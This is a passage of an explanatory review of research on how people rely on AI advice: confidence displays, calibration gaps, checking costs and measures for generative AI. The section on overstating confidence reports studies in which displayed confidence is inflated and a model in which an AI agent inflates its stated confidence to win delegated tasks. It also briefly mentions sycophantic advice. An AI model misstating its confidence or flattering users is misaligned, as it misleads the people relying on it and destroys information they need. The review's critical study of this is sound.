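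Asking the model for a percentage doesn't necessarily solve the problem. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports that small models, with 3 to 9 billion parameters, gave close to the maximum confidence more than 90% of the time, whether or not they were right. A measure calculated from the models' internal probabilities separated correct answers from wrong ones much better, so those probabilities contained useful information that the stated percentages didn't reflect. Larger models may do better.

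*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) measured how much of a model's internal confidence people pick up from its text. In the first experiment, 122 people read answers and explanations from GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 or GPT-4o and estimated the probability that each answer was right. The *calibration gap* is the difference between how well people's estimates match the model's accuracy and how well its internal confidence does. The *discrimination gap* is the difference between how well people's estimates separate right answers from wrong ones and how well the model's internal confidence does.

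Both gaps were large. The models' internal confidence had an AUC of 0.75 to 0.78, while people's estimates had an AUC of about 0.6, not much better than guessing. On the multiple-choice questions, people also overestimated the models' accuracy.

In a second experiment with 179 people, the researchers varied the length of the explanations and how sure they sounded. Longer explanations made people more confident in the answers but no better at telling which were right. But people responded sensibly to phrases such as "I am not sure", and both gaps narrowed when the wording matched the model's internal confidence.

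This is encouraging, but Steyvers and colleagues simulated the matching afterwards by keeping only the ratings for which the wording fit. The models are also old, so the gaps may have changed. The result still suggests why hedging helps only if it is selective. *Referential Uncertainty in Human--AI Collaboration* (2026) describes earlier research in which hedging made people less confident and less likely to accept answers, but no more accurate.

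The format of a number can matter as much as its calibration. In *Designing for Appropriate Reliance* (2024), people responded much the same way to calibrated and uncalibrated percentages. Calibrated frequencies, such as 8 times out of 10, worked better. When the AI agreed with a wrong answer, people who saw percentages became more confident in it, but those who saw calibrated frequencies did not. RAIR and RSR would not capture this benefit.

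### Following the confidence without deciding better

Even users who respond to confidence as designers intend may not make better decisions. In *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration*, Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020) asked 72 people to predict from census data whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year. In each of 40 trials, participants made a prediction and then chose between their own answer and the AI's. Half of them saw the AI's confidence, which the researchers had confirmed was well calibrated.

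People who saw the AI's confidence chose its answer more often when that confidence was above 80%. Those who didn't see it chose the AI's answer about equally often at every confidence level. Zhang and colleagues call this better trust calibration, although they measured behaviour, not attitudes. Final accuracy did not improve significantly.

This is probably because the cases that were hard for the AI were also hard for people. The AI was right 75% of the time and people 65%, and the AI was more accurate than people at every level of its confidence. Someone with no other information about a case should therefore have followed the AI even when its confidence was low. In the hundred-case example, the AI's confidence is useful because the user does better than the AI on the unusual cases. But the experiment had only nine people in each of its eight conditions, so it could have missed a small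 benefit.

One chatbot answer can contain several claims that aren't equally certain. Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026), in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, had 192 people answer eight difficult medical questions with help from a language model that was wrong on four of them. One group saw no information about uncertainty. The others saw an uncertainty score for the whole answer, a score for each step of the reasoning, or red shading on individual words according to how low a probability the model had assigned them.

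Shading individual words made people agree with the model more often (73% of cases, compared with 67% in the group that saw no uncertainty). They accepted more of its correct answers (89% compared with 83%) but also more of its wrong ones (57% compared with 52%). People who saw a score for each step clicked fewer links and did fewer web searches, perhaps because they felt the steps had already been checked. Accuracy was between 62% and 66% in all four groups, with no significant differences.

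This experiment doesn't test the effect of well-calibrated confidence. Villavicencio and colleagues deliberately did not select answers for the quality of their uncertainty scores, because current systems are often overconfident. They also used a different method and visual design for each level of detail, so they can't attribute the differences to detail alone. The result is more useful as a warning that showing uncertainty can make people check less.

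### Why calibrated confidence can be insufficient

A user with her own information has to combine the AI's confidence with her own. Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez (2023), in *Human-Aligned Calibration for AI-Assisted Decision Making*, prove that this can go wrong even if the AI is perfectly calibrated and the user is sensible. They assume that a sensible user follows a *monotone* policy, meaning she never becomes less willing to act when her own confidence or the AI's goes up.

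Here is an invented example in which a doctor decides whether to treat 400 patients.

| AI's confidence that treatment would help | Doctor's own confidence | Patients | Patients who would benefit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | Low | 100 | 60 |
| 50% | High | 100 | 40 |
| 80% | Low | 100 | 65 |
| 80% | High | 100 | 95 |

The AI is perfectly calibrated, since treatment would help 100 of the 200 patients it gives a 50% chance of benefiting and 160 of the 200 it gives an 80% chance. The doctor's confidence is also informative, since treatment would help 67.5% of patients when her confidence is high and 62.5% when it is low. But among the patients the AI puts at 50%, treatment would help a smaller share of those she is confident about than of the rest. This could happen if a striking symptom that makes her confident usually has a harmless cause in the patients the AI is unsure about.

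If both kinds of mistake are equally bad, she should treat everyone except the patients for whom the AI gives 50% and her own confidence is high. She would then make 280 correct decisions. But this policy is not monotone, because when the AI gives 50%, she treats patients if her own confidence is low and turns them away if it is high. A monotone policy can give her at most 260 correct decisions, for example by treating everyone.

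The proof works the same way. It takes one value of the AI's confidence and two levels of the user's, and sets the true probability below the threshold for acting when the user is more confident and above it when the user is less confident. It then fills in the other cases so that, overall, the AI is calibrated and the user's confidence is informative. Calibration can't prevent this because it holds on average over everyone who receives a given confidence value, not separately for more and less confident users.

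Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez therefore propose a further condition, *human alignment*. If h is the user's confidence and b the AI's, perfect alignment requires:

**P(outcome | h, b) ≤ P(outcome | h′, b′) whenever h ≤ h′ and b ≤ b′**

The outcome must never become less likely when neither confidence has fallen. Under this condition, some monotone policy is the best policy. If violations are no larger than α, and a correct decision is worth 1 and a wrong one 0, some monotone policy falls short of the best policy by at most 2.5α per decision on average.

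One way to achieve alignment is *multicalibration*, which here means calibrating the AI separately for each level of the user's confidence. In the example, the AI would give 60%, 40%, 65% and 95% for the four groups, and the doctor could treat whenever the number was above 50%. She would no longer need to weigh her own confidence, because the AI's number already accounts for it. But the system would have to ask for her confidence first, which may anchor her, and its developers would need enough past cases at each confidence level.

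The proof shows that a good policy exists, but not that people will find it. The researchers reanalysed 15,063 predictions by 471 people on four tasks. People did better with the AI than alone on all four, but they beat the AI only at recognising cities, the task with the best alignment. Since the tasks differed in other ways, the researchers advise caution in attributing this result to alignment.

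Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez (2025), in *Human-Alignment Influences the Utility of AI-assisted Decision Making*, had 703 people guess the colour of a card drawn from a pile of 65. Participants saw 21 of the cards and guessed, then saw a perfectly calibrated AI's confidence that the card was red and could revise their guess. The researchers varied alignment by biasing which cards people saw.

People whose first guess was not the best one were at least 15 percentage points more likely to correct it in the groups with better alignment. But these groups also saw different cards, so they differed in information as well as alignment. A cleaner comparison chose the cards the same way and used multicalibration to change only the AI's confidence. This improved people's final guesses by about 2 points. Alignment probably matters, but multicalibration has so far brought only a small gain.

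### Overstating confidence on purpose

If people give good advice too little weight, a designer could make the AI sound surer than it is. Vodrahalli, Gerstenberg and Zou (2022), in *Uncalibrated Models Can Improve Human-AI Collaboration*, tested this idea. They trained a model to predict how people respond to advice, then used it to find the distortion that would make people's final answers most accurate. For the answer the AI favours, the distortion has this form:

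**log-odds of displayed confidence = α × log-odds of actual confidence + β**

If α and β are both 1, for example, an actual confidence of 60% appears as 80%, and 80% appears as 92%.

New participants then judged paintings, photographs of cities, sarcastic comments and people's incomes, seeing either the original confidence or the distorted one. The distortion improved accuracy on nearly all the tasks. In a British sample that did two of these tasks, final accuracy was 5.2 points higher with the distorted confidence. The "AI" was the average answer of earlier participants, which was right 78% to 90% of the time, compared with 64% to 73% for people alone.

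The distortion doesn't change how the AI's answers rank by confidence, so it leaves the AUC unchanged and gives people no new information about which answers are wrong. It helps mainly by making people more willing to accept advice that is usually better than their own judgment. In simulations, the gain was 3.1 points when the advice was right 85% of the time, but only 0.7 points when it was right 75%.

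*Overconfident and Unconfident AI Hinder Human-AI Collaboration* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment in which AI overconfidence did harm. In it, 126 people tried to identify cities from photographs with an AI that was right 70% of the time and gave an average confidence of 60%, 70% or 80%.

| Average confidence of the AI | Advice adopted | Gain in accuracy from the advice |
| --- | --- | --- |
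| 60% (underconfident) | 40% | 6.5 points |
| 70% (matches accuracy) | 57% | 11.9 points |
| 80% (overconfident) | 70% | 7.2 points |

The results may differ because the advice differed in quality. An AI that is right 70% of the time makes more errors for people to accept. A designer who overstates confidence is therefore assuming that the AI is much better than its users and will stay that way. Matching average confidence to accuracy worked best here, although this is a weaker standard than an ECE of 0.

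### Deception and fragility

Vodrahalli and colleagues concede that their method can mislead users and isn't suitable for practical use. They also suggest that the distortion could be seen as a nudge. If people treat 80% as though it were 65%, showing them a higher number might give them a more accurate belief, and perhaps only the accuracy of that belief matters.

This would be a good defence if the display had been designed to produce accurate beliefs, but the researchers chose their distortion to produce correct final answers, which someone might reach through an inflated belief about the AI. People also use a confidence score for more than one decision. A doctor might order a biopsy when the AI has a 20% chance of error but not when it has an 8% chance. Showing her 92% confidence instead of 80% would then mislead her into skipping the biopsy, even if it improved her diagnosis.

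The distortion may also lose its effect once people notice it. In *Learning to Trust*, Li and Steyvers (2026) had 200 people judge whether an AI was right, using only its confidence, and told them after each of 50 trials whether their judgment was correct. With an overconfident AI, participants' accuracy rose from 55% in the first ten trials to 87% in the last ten, about as high as with an AI whose confidence was undistorted (86%).

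The researchers describe this learning with a formula much like the one for the distortion:

**log-odds of perceived accuracy = b + w × log-odds of stated confidence**

Here b is the person's baseline trust and w is their sensitivity to the AI's confidence. At first, people treated a stated confidence of 50% as a 65% chance of being right. By the end, those with the overconfident AI treated it as about a 13% chance. When the researchers reversed the scale so that high confidence meant low accuracy, 44% of participants failed to learn the pattern, compared with fewer than 15% in each of the other groups.

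Learning was unusually easy under these conditions because the AI's confidence separated right from wrong answers almost perfectly and feedback was immediate. Without such help, people in the city experiment rarely noticed a distortion. Only 26% of those with the overconfident AI recognised that it was overconfident. Distortion is therefore most likely to last where users get little feedback, because they are least able to detect it there.

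People can also rely on an AI too little once they learn that its confidence is miscalibrated. In a second experiment, Li and colleagues told participants about the miscalibration and gave them feedback. About three-quarters then recognised it, but they also lost trust in the AI's accuracy, which hadn't changed, and rejected too much of its advice. Their results with the AI did not improve. According to *A Diachronic Perspective on User Trust in AI under Uncertainty* (2023), as few as five miscalibrated answers, especially confident wrong ones, can reduce trust for many later interactions.

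Accepting distorted confidence reports when they benefit the user would also make it harder to object to distortion that benefits the company. *The Confidence Game* (2026) models an AI agent that gains when users delegate tasks to it, where users don't know how honest or able the agent is. In the two-period version of the model, honest reporting is not an equilibrium, and an agent that cares little enough about the future always does best by inflating its confidence.

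In tests with a language model as the agent, its distorted reports eliminated 68% of the gains from delegation. Users could in principle recover some of that loss by correcting for the distortion, as people did in the learning experiment. But 71% of the loss, or almost half of all the gains, could not be recovered because the reports no longer contained the necessary information. The user in the hundred-case example would have the same problem if a model that could give 90% and 57% always gave 95%.

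Designers who want people to accept more advice can instead tell them how often the AI is right. This helped with the hotel reviews, and it doesn't misstate the confidence of any prediction.

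## What appropriate reliance means when no single answer is correct

Most measures of reliance require advice that is either right or wrong and a person who accepts or rejects it. These conditions often don't hold when people use AI to write essays and code, plan projects or think through personal problems. Passi, Dhanorkar and Vorvoreanu (2024), in *Appropriate reliance on GenAI*, a synthesis of about 50 papers for Microsoft, trace the difficulty to two assumptions in most studies of reliance: that researchers know whether each output is correct, and that an output is either entirely right or entirely wrong.

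Suppose someone asks a chatbot to draft a funding application, and the facts are accurate but the argument is weak and the tone is wrong. They keep the structure, rewrite the opening and ask for a new ending, so they neither simply accept nor reject the draft. Researchers can't calculate RAIR or RSR because the person didn't write their own version first. Two reviewers might also disagree about whether the edits improved the draft. Ibrahim and colleagues describe another case, in which someone agrees with a chatbot's argument for one option but chooses the other. An agreement rate would count this as no reliance, although the argument may have changed how the person thought about the choice.

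Passi and colleagues consider strategy-graded reliance better suited to generative AI, because users can reasonably expect the AI to do better than they would without knowing whether a particular output is right. For practical evaluation, they suggest testing whether the person and the AI together do better than either alone. Both suggestions require a measure of quality. For example, a user can't reasonably expect an AI to write a better application unless someone has judged earlier applications.

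### One report, three scores

In this invented example, an AI drafts a report containing ten factual claims, two of which are false. The user checks four claims, finds that one is false and corrects it. She accepts the other six unchecked, including the second false claim. The work takes her 50 minutes. When she writes such reports alone, each takes two hours and contains an average of 0.5 false claims.

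| What researchers score | Her score |
| --- | --- |
| Single claims | Accepts 1 of 2 false claims and all 8 true ones |
| The edited report, compared with her work without AI | 70 minutes saved, 0.5 more false claims |
| Checking | Checks 4 of 10 claims |

Researchers can reuse the older measures of over-reliance and under-reliance if they score each claim separately. Suppose a user edits an AI-written report, correcting one of its two false claims and keeping all the true ones. Her over-reliance rate is 50% and her under-reliance rate is 0%. If researchers scored the report as a whole, it would be wrong both before and after her edits, and she would get no credit for the correction.

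The score depends on how researchers divide the text into claims. "Sales rose 5% because of the new advert" could count as one false claim, or as a true claim about the rise and a false one about its cause. Bańka and Chudziak (2026), in *More Claims, Less Evidence*, also point out that some claims in real documents may matter more than others.

Claim-level scores also miss omissions. If a draft note leaves out a patient's allergy, every claim in it can still be true. According to *For the record*, a review of AI note-taking in healthcare, clinicians may find omissions especially hard to spot because they have to recognise what is absent.

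Ibrahim and colleagues suggest also measuring *edit distance*, or how much the text changes between the AI's draft and the final version. This doesn't require knowing which claims are true. But it doesn't measure how important the changes are, since correcting a dose from 5 mg to 50 mg adds one character, while polishing the style can change every sentence. *What do clinicians edit in ambient AI-drafted clinical documentation?* similarly criticizes text-similarity scores for giving a total for each note without showing what content changed.

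An experiment by Biro and colleagues shows how edits can mislead as a measure of reliance. PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* says that 20 primary care physicians reviewed AI-drafted replies to 18 patient messages, and four of the drafts contained errors. According to Epocrates, the physicians sent 35% to 45% of the erroneous drafts without any edits, and 13 to 15 physicians failed to deal adequately with the errors. If those ranges describe individual drafts, seven to nine physicians changed nothing in a given draft, and at least four more edited it but left the error in. A measure based on edits would count those who edited the draft as relying on the AI less than those who sent it unchanged.

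### Desirable and undesirable outputs

Ibrahim and colleagues describe appropriate reliance as relying on AI advice when it is desirable or helpful, and not relying on it otherwise. Researchers can then measure reliance on each kind of output separately, even when several different outputs would be good.

Measuring reliance when no single answer is correct works best if some outputs are obviously bad. Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026), in *Tailored to you*, gave people a task in which an AI suggested alternative uses for a household item. Some suggestions were impossible, and the researchers recorded whether people accepted them. A brick, for example, has many good uses, but it can't be used as a sponge. The task can detect only gross over-reliance because it doesn't distinguish good suggestions from mediocre ones.

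Researchers can also vary the quality of the reasons given for advice. Akbulut and colleagues cite an experiment by Landes and colleagues (2026) in which people adopted moral advice from AI less often when its justification was poor. This suggests that people can tell better advice from worse on questions with no agreed answer. However, a bad recommendation can come with good reasons, so a researcher who labels advice by its justification may count reliance on a bad recommendation as appropriate.

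For most essays and plans, someone has to decide which outputs are desirable. If three of five graders approve of a plan and two don't, the majority would consider following it appropriate and the minority would consider it over-reliance. Researchers should report such disagreement, because a single over-reliance rate would hide it.

Partly for this reason, Ibrahim and colleagues recommend judging what happens after people use an output:

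- Appropriate reliance is relying on the AI and achieving the desired outcome.
- Over-reliance is relying on the AI and not achieving it.
- Under-reliance is not relying on the AI and not achieving the outcome, when only relying on it would have.

The definition of over-reliance is too broad. Suppose a job applicant follows sensible interview advice from a chatbot, but the employer had already chosen someone else. By this definition she over-relied, because she followed the advice and didn't get the job, even though ignoring it wouldn't have helped. The definition of under-reliance avoids this problem by taking into account what would have happened otherwise. The definition of over-reliance should do the same, and cover only cases where the person would have succeeded without the AI. Researchers would then need to know how people do without the AI.

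### Comparing the edited result with work done alone

Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, proposes a way to make that comparison. One group works with AI and another without it, and an auditor then examines the finished work without knowing which group produced it. This shows how much time the AI saves and how many extra errors end up in the final version. If the AI saves time but adds errors, whether it is worth using depends on what an error costs:

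**Break-even cost of an error = minutes saved per task ÷ extra errors per task**

For the report, this is 70 ÷ 0.5 = 140 minutes. If correcting a false claim later usually takes longer than that, the user would do better to write her reports alone.

This method doesn't require researchers to work out which parts of a draft the user accepted. It also reveals losses in quality that completion times alone would not. Lijo cites an experiment by Dell'Acqua and colleagues in which consultants used AI on a task chosen to be just beyond its abilities. They finished faster than consultants without AI but were 19 percentage points less likely to be right.

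Quality usually has more than one dimension. A program can pass every test and still be hard to maintain, and a holiday plan can be cheap but exhausting. Researchers can report each dimension separately, but someone still has to weigh them to decide whether the result improved overall.

The finished work may also matter less than what a person learns by producing it. *Measuring How Students Rely on Generative AI in Academic Writing* (2026) describes students' reliance as iterative and spread across the whole process of composing a text. If a student submits a better essay but learns less from writing it, comparing essays would favour using AI even though the student lost much of the benefit of the assignment. A teacher would need to test what the student can later do without AI.

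### Recording whether people check

Researchers don't need to know which of an AI's claims are false to observe whether people check them. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that heavy reliance with little checking may be a sign of over-reliance, even when the usual measures look good.

In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) recorded whether people agreed with a chatbot's answers and whether they checked them. They gave 308 people eight difficult yes-or-no questions, such as whether more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil. Participants saw an answer to each question from a fictional chatbot called Theta, which was right half the time. Some answers came with an explanation, some with links to three sources, some with both and some with neither.

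| Theta's answer came with | Agreed when it was right | Agreed when it was wrong | Correct final answers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing else | 67.2% | 78.2% | 44.5% |
| An explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | 47.7% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 52.6% |
| Both | 79.9% | 76.9% | 51.5% |

People who saw only an answer agreed with wrong answers more often than right ones, probably because the researchers had chosen questions that most people got wrong in a pilot. Adding explanations made people agree more often with both right and wrong answers. Adding sources made them agree more often with right answers and less often with wrong ones, so they became better at telling the two apart.

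Contradictions in an explanation also seem to have made people less likely to accept a wrong answer. Three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. One said that over two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, but gave populations of 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for South America. People agreed with wrong answers 69.7% of the time when the explanation contradicted itself and 83.3% of the time when it didn't. Kim and colleagues did not control which explanations were inconsistent, so differences between the questions may account for some of this gap. No explanation for a right answer contradicted itself, so the experiment can't show whether contradictions would also lead people to reject right answers.

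Of the 308 participants, 189 never clicked on a source, and people clicked in only about a quarter of the cases where they could. When Theta was wrong, people who clicked gave the right answer 37.0% of the time, compared with 24.2% for those who didn't. The people who clicked may have been more careful anyway, so the links may not account for the whole difference. Even after clicking, people agreed with Theta's wrong answer in 63% of cases, although the sources were generally accurate and relevant. Clicks don't measure whether people found or understood the evidence.

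Kelley, Feldmann and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,503 Americans for *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes*. Many reported checking AI output, for example by comparing it with other online resources. Such answers don't show how often people check or whether they find the mistakes, so surveys can't replace observing people as they use AI.

Time is an equally imperfect measure. *Same Scrutiny, More Time* (Khojah, de Oliveira Neto and colleagues, 2026) tracked the eye movements of 32 software practitioners as they reviewed four short Python files. People wrote all the code, except for faults the researchers added, but labels attributed some sections to an AI tool. Each section carried the label for some participants and not for others, so the quality of the code couldn't explain any difference between labelled and unlabelled sections.

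Participants spent up to 60% more time looking at complex code when it carried the label, but the length of their eye movements, which the researchers used to measure thoroughness, did not change. Khojah and colleagues did not score how many faults participants found, so it isn't clear whether the extra time helped. It may have, since an earlier study they cite found that people who looked longer at faulty code found more bugs.

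People can also check faster without checking better. In *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026), people judged AI-generated answers using the full source document, passages retrieved from it, or an explanation written by a language model. They were faster with passages or explanations than with the full document. But explanations also led them to rely more on the answers and made them worse at detecting wrong ones.

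### How much checking is enough

If checking were the standard for appropriate reliance, the user should have checked all ten claims in her report. In *Fact-Check Your Information (FYI)* (2026), 22 people fact-checking an article reached an average of six verdicts in 24 minutes, or about four minutes per verdict. At that speed, her four checks took 16 of her 50 minutes. Checking the other six claims would bring her total to 74 minutes, still well under the two hours she needs to write the report alone. But if each check took nine minutes, checking all ten would bring her total to more than two hours.

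She probably stopped checking too early. One of the four claims she checked was false, so at the same rate she could expect 1.5 false claims among the other six. Checking those six at four minutes each would take 24 minutes, which would be worthwhile if each error would otherwise take more than 16 minutes to deal with later.

More generally, checking a claim is worthwhile if:

**chance that it is false × cost of leaving the error in > cost of checking**

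A four-minute check is worthwhile for a claim with a 2% chance of being false if an error would waste ten hours, because the expected loss is 12 minutes. The same check isn't worthwhile for a claim with a 20% chance of being false if an error would waste only ten minutes, because the expected loss is two minutes. A good checking score would therefore measure whether people check the riskiest claims, as well as how many they check. *Epistemic Trustworthiness in Generative AI* (2026) similarly recommends that systems slow users down in proportion to the risk.

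Medical documents show why the right amount of checking depends on the task. *For the record* reports that human review reduced clinically significant errors in speech-recognition notes from 63.6% to 7.8%, which is worth several minutes per note. But Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026) describes an analysis of 146,000 conversations suggesting that doctors may spend longer editing an AI's draft reply to a patient than writing the reply themselves.

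Lijo turns the trade-off into a model. Suppose that finding an error takes five minutes on average, repairing it takes ten, and an error that slips through costs 600. Checking pays only if the chance that a draft contains an error is above:

**time to find an error ÷ (cost of missing it − cost of repairing it) = 5 ÷ 590 ≈ 0.85%**

If 10% of drafts contain an error, the best policy in this model is to check each draft for about 12 minutes. A reviewer who believes the rate is only 1% would check for less than a minute. She would save about 12 minutes per draft but let through ten times as many errors, for an overall loss of about 34 minutes after including the time someone spends dealing with them. The exact times depend on assumptions about how quickly people find errors. Lijo tested the model on AI reviewers, not people, but a person who underestimates the error rate seems unlikely to check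 more.

In this model, better AI doesn't necessarily lead to fewer errors in finished work. As drafts improve, a sensible user checks them less, so the share of drafts with an undetected error stays at 0.85%. Further improvement reduces errors in the finished work only once fewer than 0.85% of drafts contain one, at which point she stops checking. Checking less is the correct response to a better system here, so a researcher who treated it as over-reliance would be mistaken.

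Making AI output easier to check would reduce errors, because people would check it more often. Passi and colleagues cite an experiment in which AI-written critiques helped people find 50% more mistakes in AI-written summaries.

Long outputs are harder to check because a few errors are easy to miss among many true claims. Bańka and Chudziak calculate what a user can conclude from a partial check that finds no errors. Suppose half of all reports are free of errors and the rest contain two false claims each. If a user checks five random claims in a ten-claim report and finds no errors, there is an 82% chance that the report is free of errors. In an 80-claim report, the same result raises the chance from 50% to only 53%. To be at least 80% sure, the user would need to check five claims in the ten-claim report or 40 in the 80-claim report.

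Bańka and Chudziak therefore recommend either making more checks in longer documents or limiting document length. Their model assumes random checks that never miss an error. Someone who knows which claims are risky can do better, but if she never checks the others, she won't discover errors she didn't expect.

Checking cannot settle some questions. A person deciding whether to change careers can verify the salaries a chatbot quotes, but not whether she should value money over free time.

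### When the user is the judge

For personal decisions, the user may be the best judge of whether advice was good. Researchers can ask users later whether they still endorse how they used the advice. This accounts for differences in values and allows time for consequences to appear.

Endorsement is a poor guide to errors people haven't noticed. The user in the example would probably endorse her report because she doesn't know that one claim is still false. In the experiment with patient messages, 75% of the physicians considered the AI drafts safe, although most of them didn't adequately address the errors.

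Advice can also influence the judgment that people later use to evaluate it. Stanford (2026) reports that Cheng, who studies sycophantic AI, worries that sycophantic advice makes it easy to avoid friction that can be productive in relationships. Someone who avoids a difficult conversation on a chatbot's advice might be pleased with the result while the relationship gets worse. Akbulut and colleagues had 992 people talk to a chatbot about relationships every day for five days. How competent and useful people found it depended more on repeated use than on whether it adapted to them personally, so later endorsement may partly reflect familiarity.

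Researchers can compare endorsement with another outcome, such as well-being. *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial with 2,302 people in the UK. After a 20-minute conversation with GPT-4o about health, careers or relationships, 75% later reported following its advice. Popular Science's *Stop asking AI for life advice* puts the figure at 60% for severe personal issues and high-stakes recommendations. Yet the advice produced no lasting improvement in well-being compared with casual conversation.

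This shows that a high rate of following advice is weak evidence that the advice is useful. It doesn't prove that people followed the advice too often, since someone who wanted help with a CV could get a better one without becoming happier overall.

Another possible test is whether advice fits the user's values. In *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons*, Park, Varadarajan and colleagues (2026) had 121 people complete a questionnaire about their values and then consider eight dilemmas, such as whether to attend a friend's birthday or prepare for a work presentation. In each dilemma, two values favoured different options, and the researchers treated the option linked to the participant's stronger value as the better fit. Participants then saw replies from three AI advisers and chose which one they would want to ask about a similar decision.

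| Recommended option | Reasons based on | Share of choices |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Favoured by her values | Her stronger value | 31% |
| Favoured by her values | The other value | 29% |
| The opposite option | Her stronger value | 40% |

Park and colleagues suggest that people may want an alternative perspective based on values they share, but the design allows a simpler explanation. Two advisers recommended the option that a participant's values favoured, and only one recommended the opposite. If people ignored the reasons and 60% preferred the favoured option, about 30% would choose each of the first two advisers and 40% would choose the third, which is almost exactly what happened. A fourth adviser that recommended the opposite option for the other reason would help to separate the explanations.

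The experiment gives clearer evidence about how much control people want to hand over. Participants later considered using the same advisers for new tasks, and could decline all of them. They did so in 12% of cases when they would only consult the adviser, 27% when it would draft a message for them to review, and 38% when it would act for them. The drafting tasks were different, but the consulting and acting tasks were the same six, so differences between tasks can't explain the gap between 12% and 38%.

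All these choices were hypothetical, and people might delegate more after seeing an adviser do a task well. Still, someone can reasonably ask an AI how to apologise to a friend but refuse to let it send the apology. A measure that records only whether they followed its advice would not capture the difference between seeking advice and delegating.
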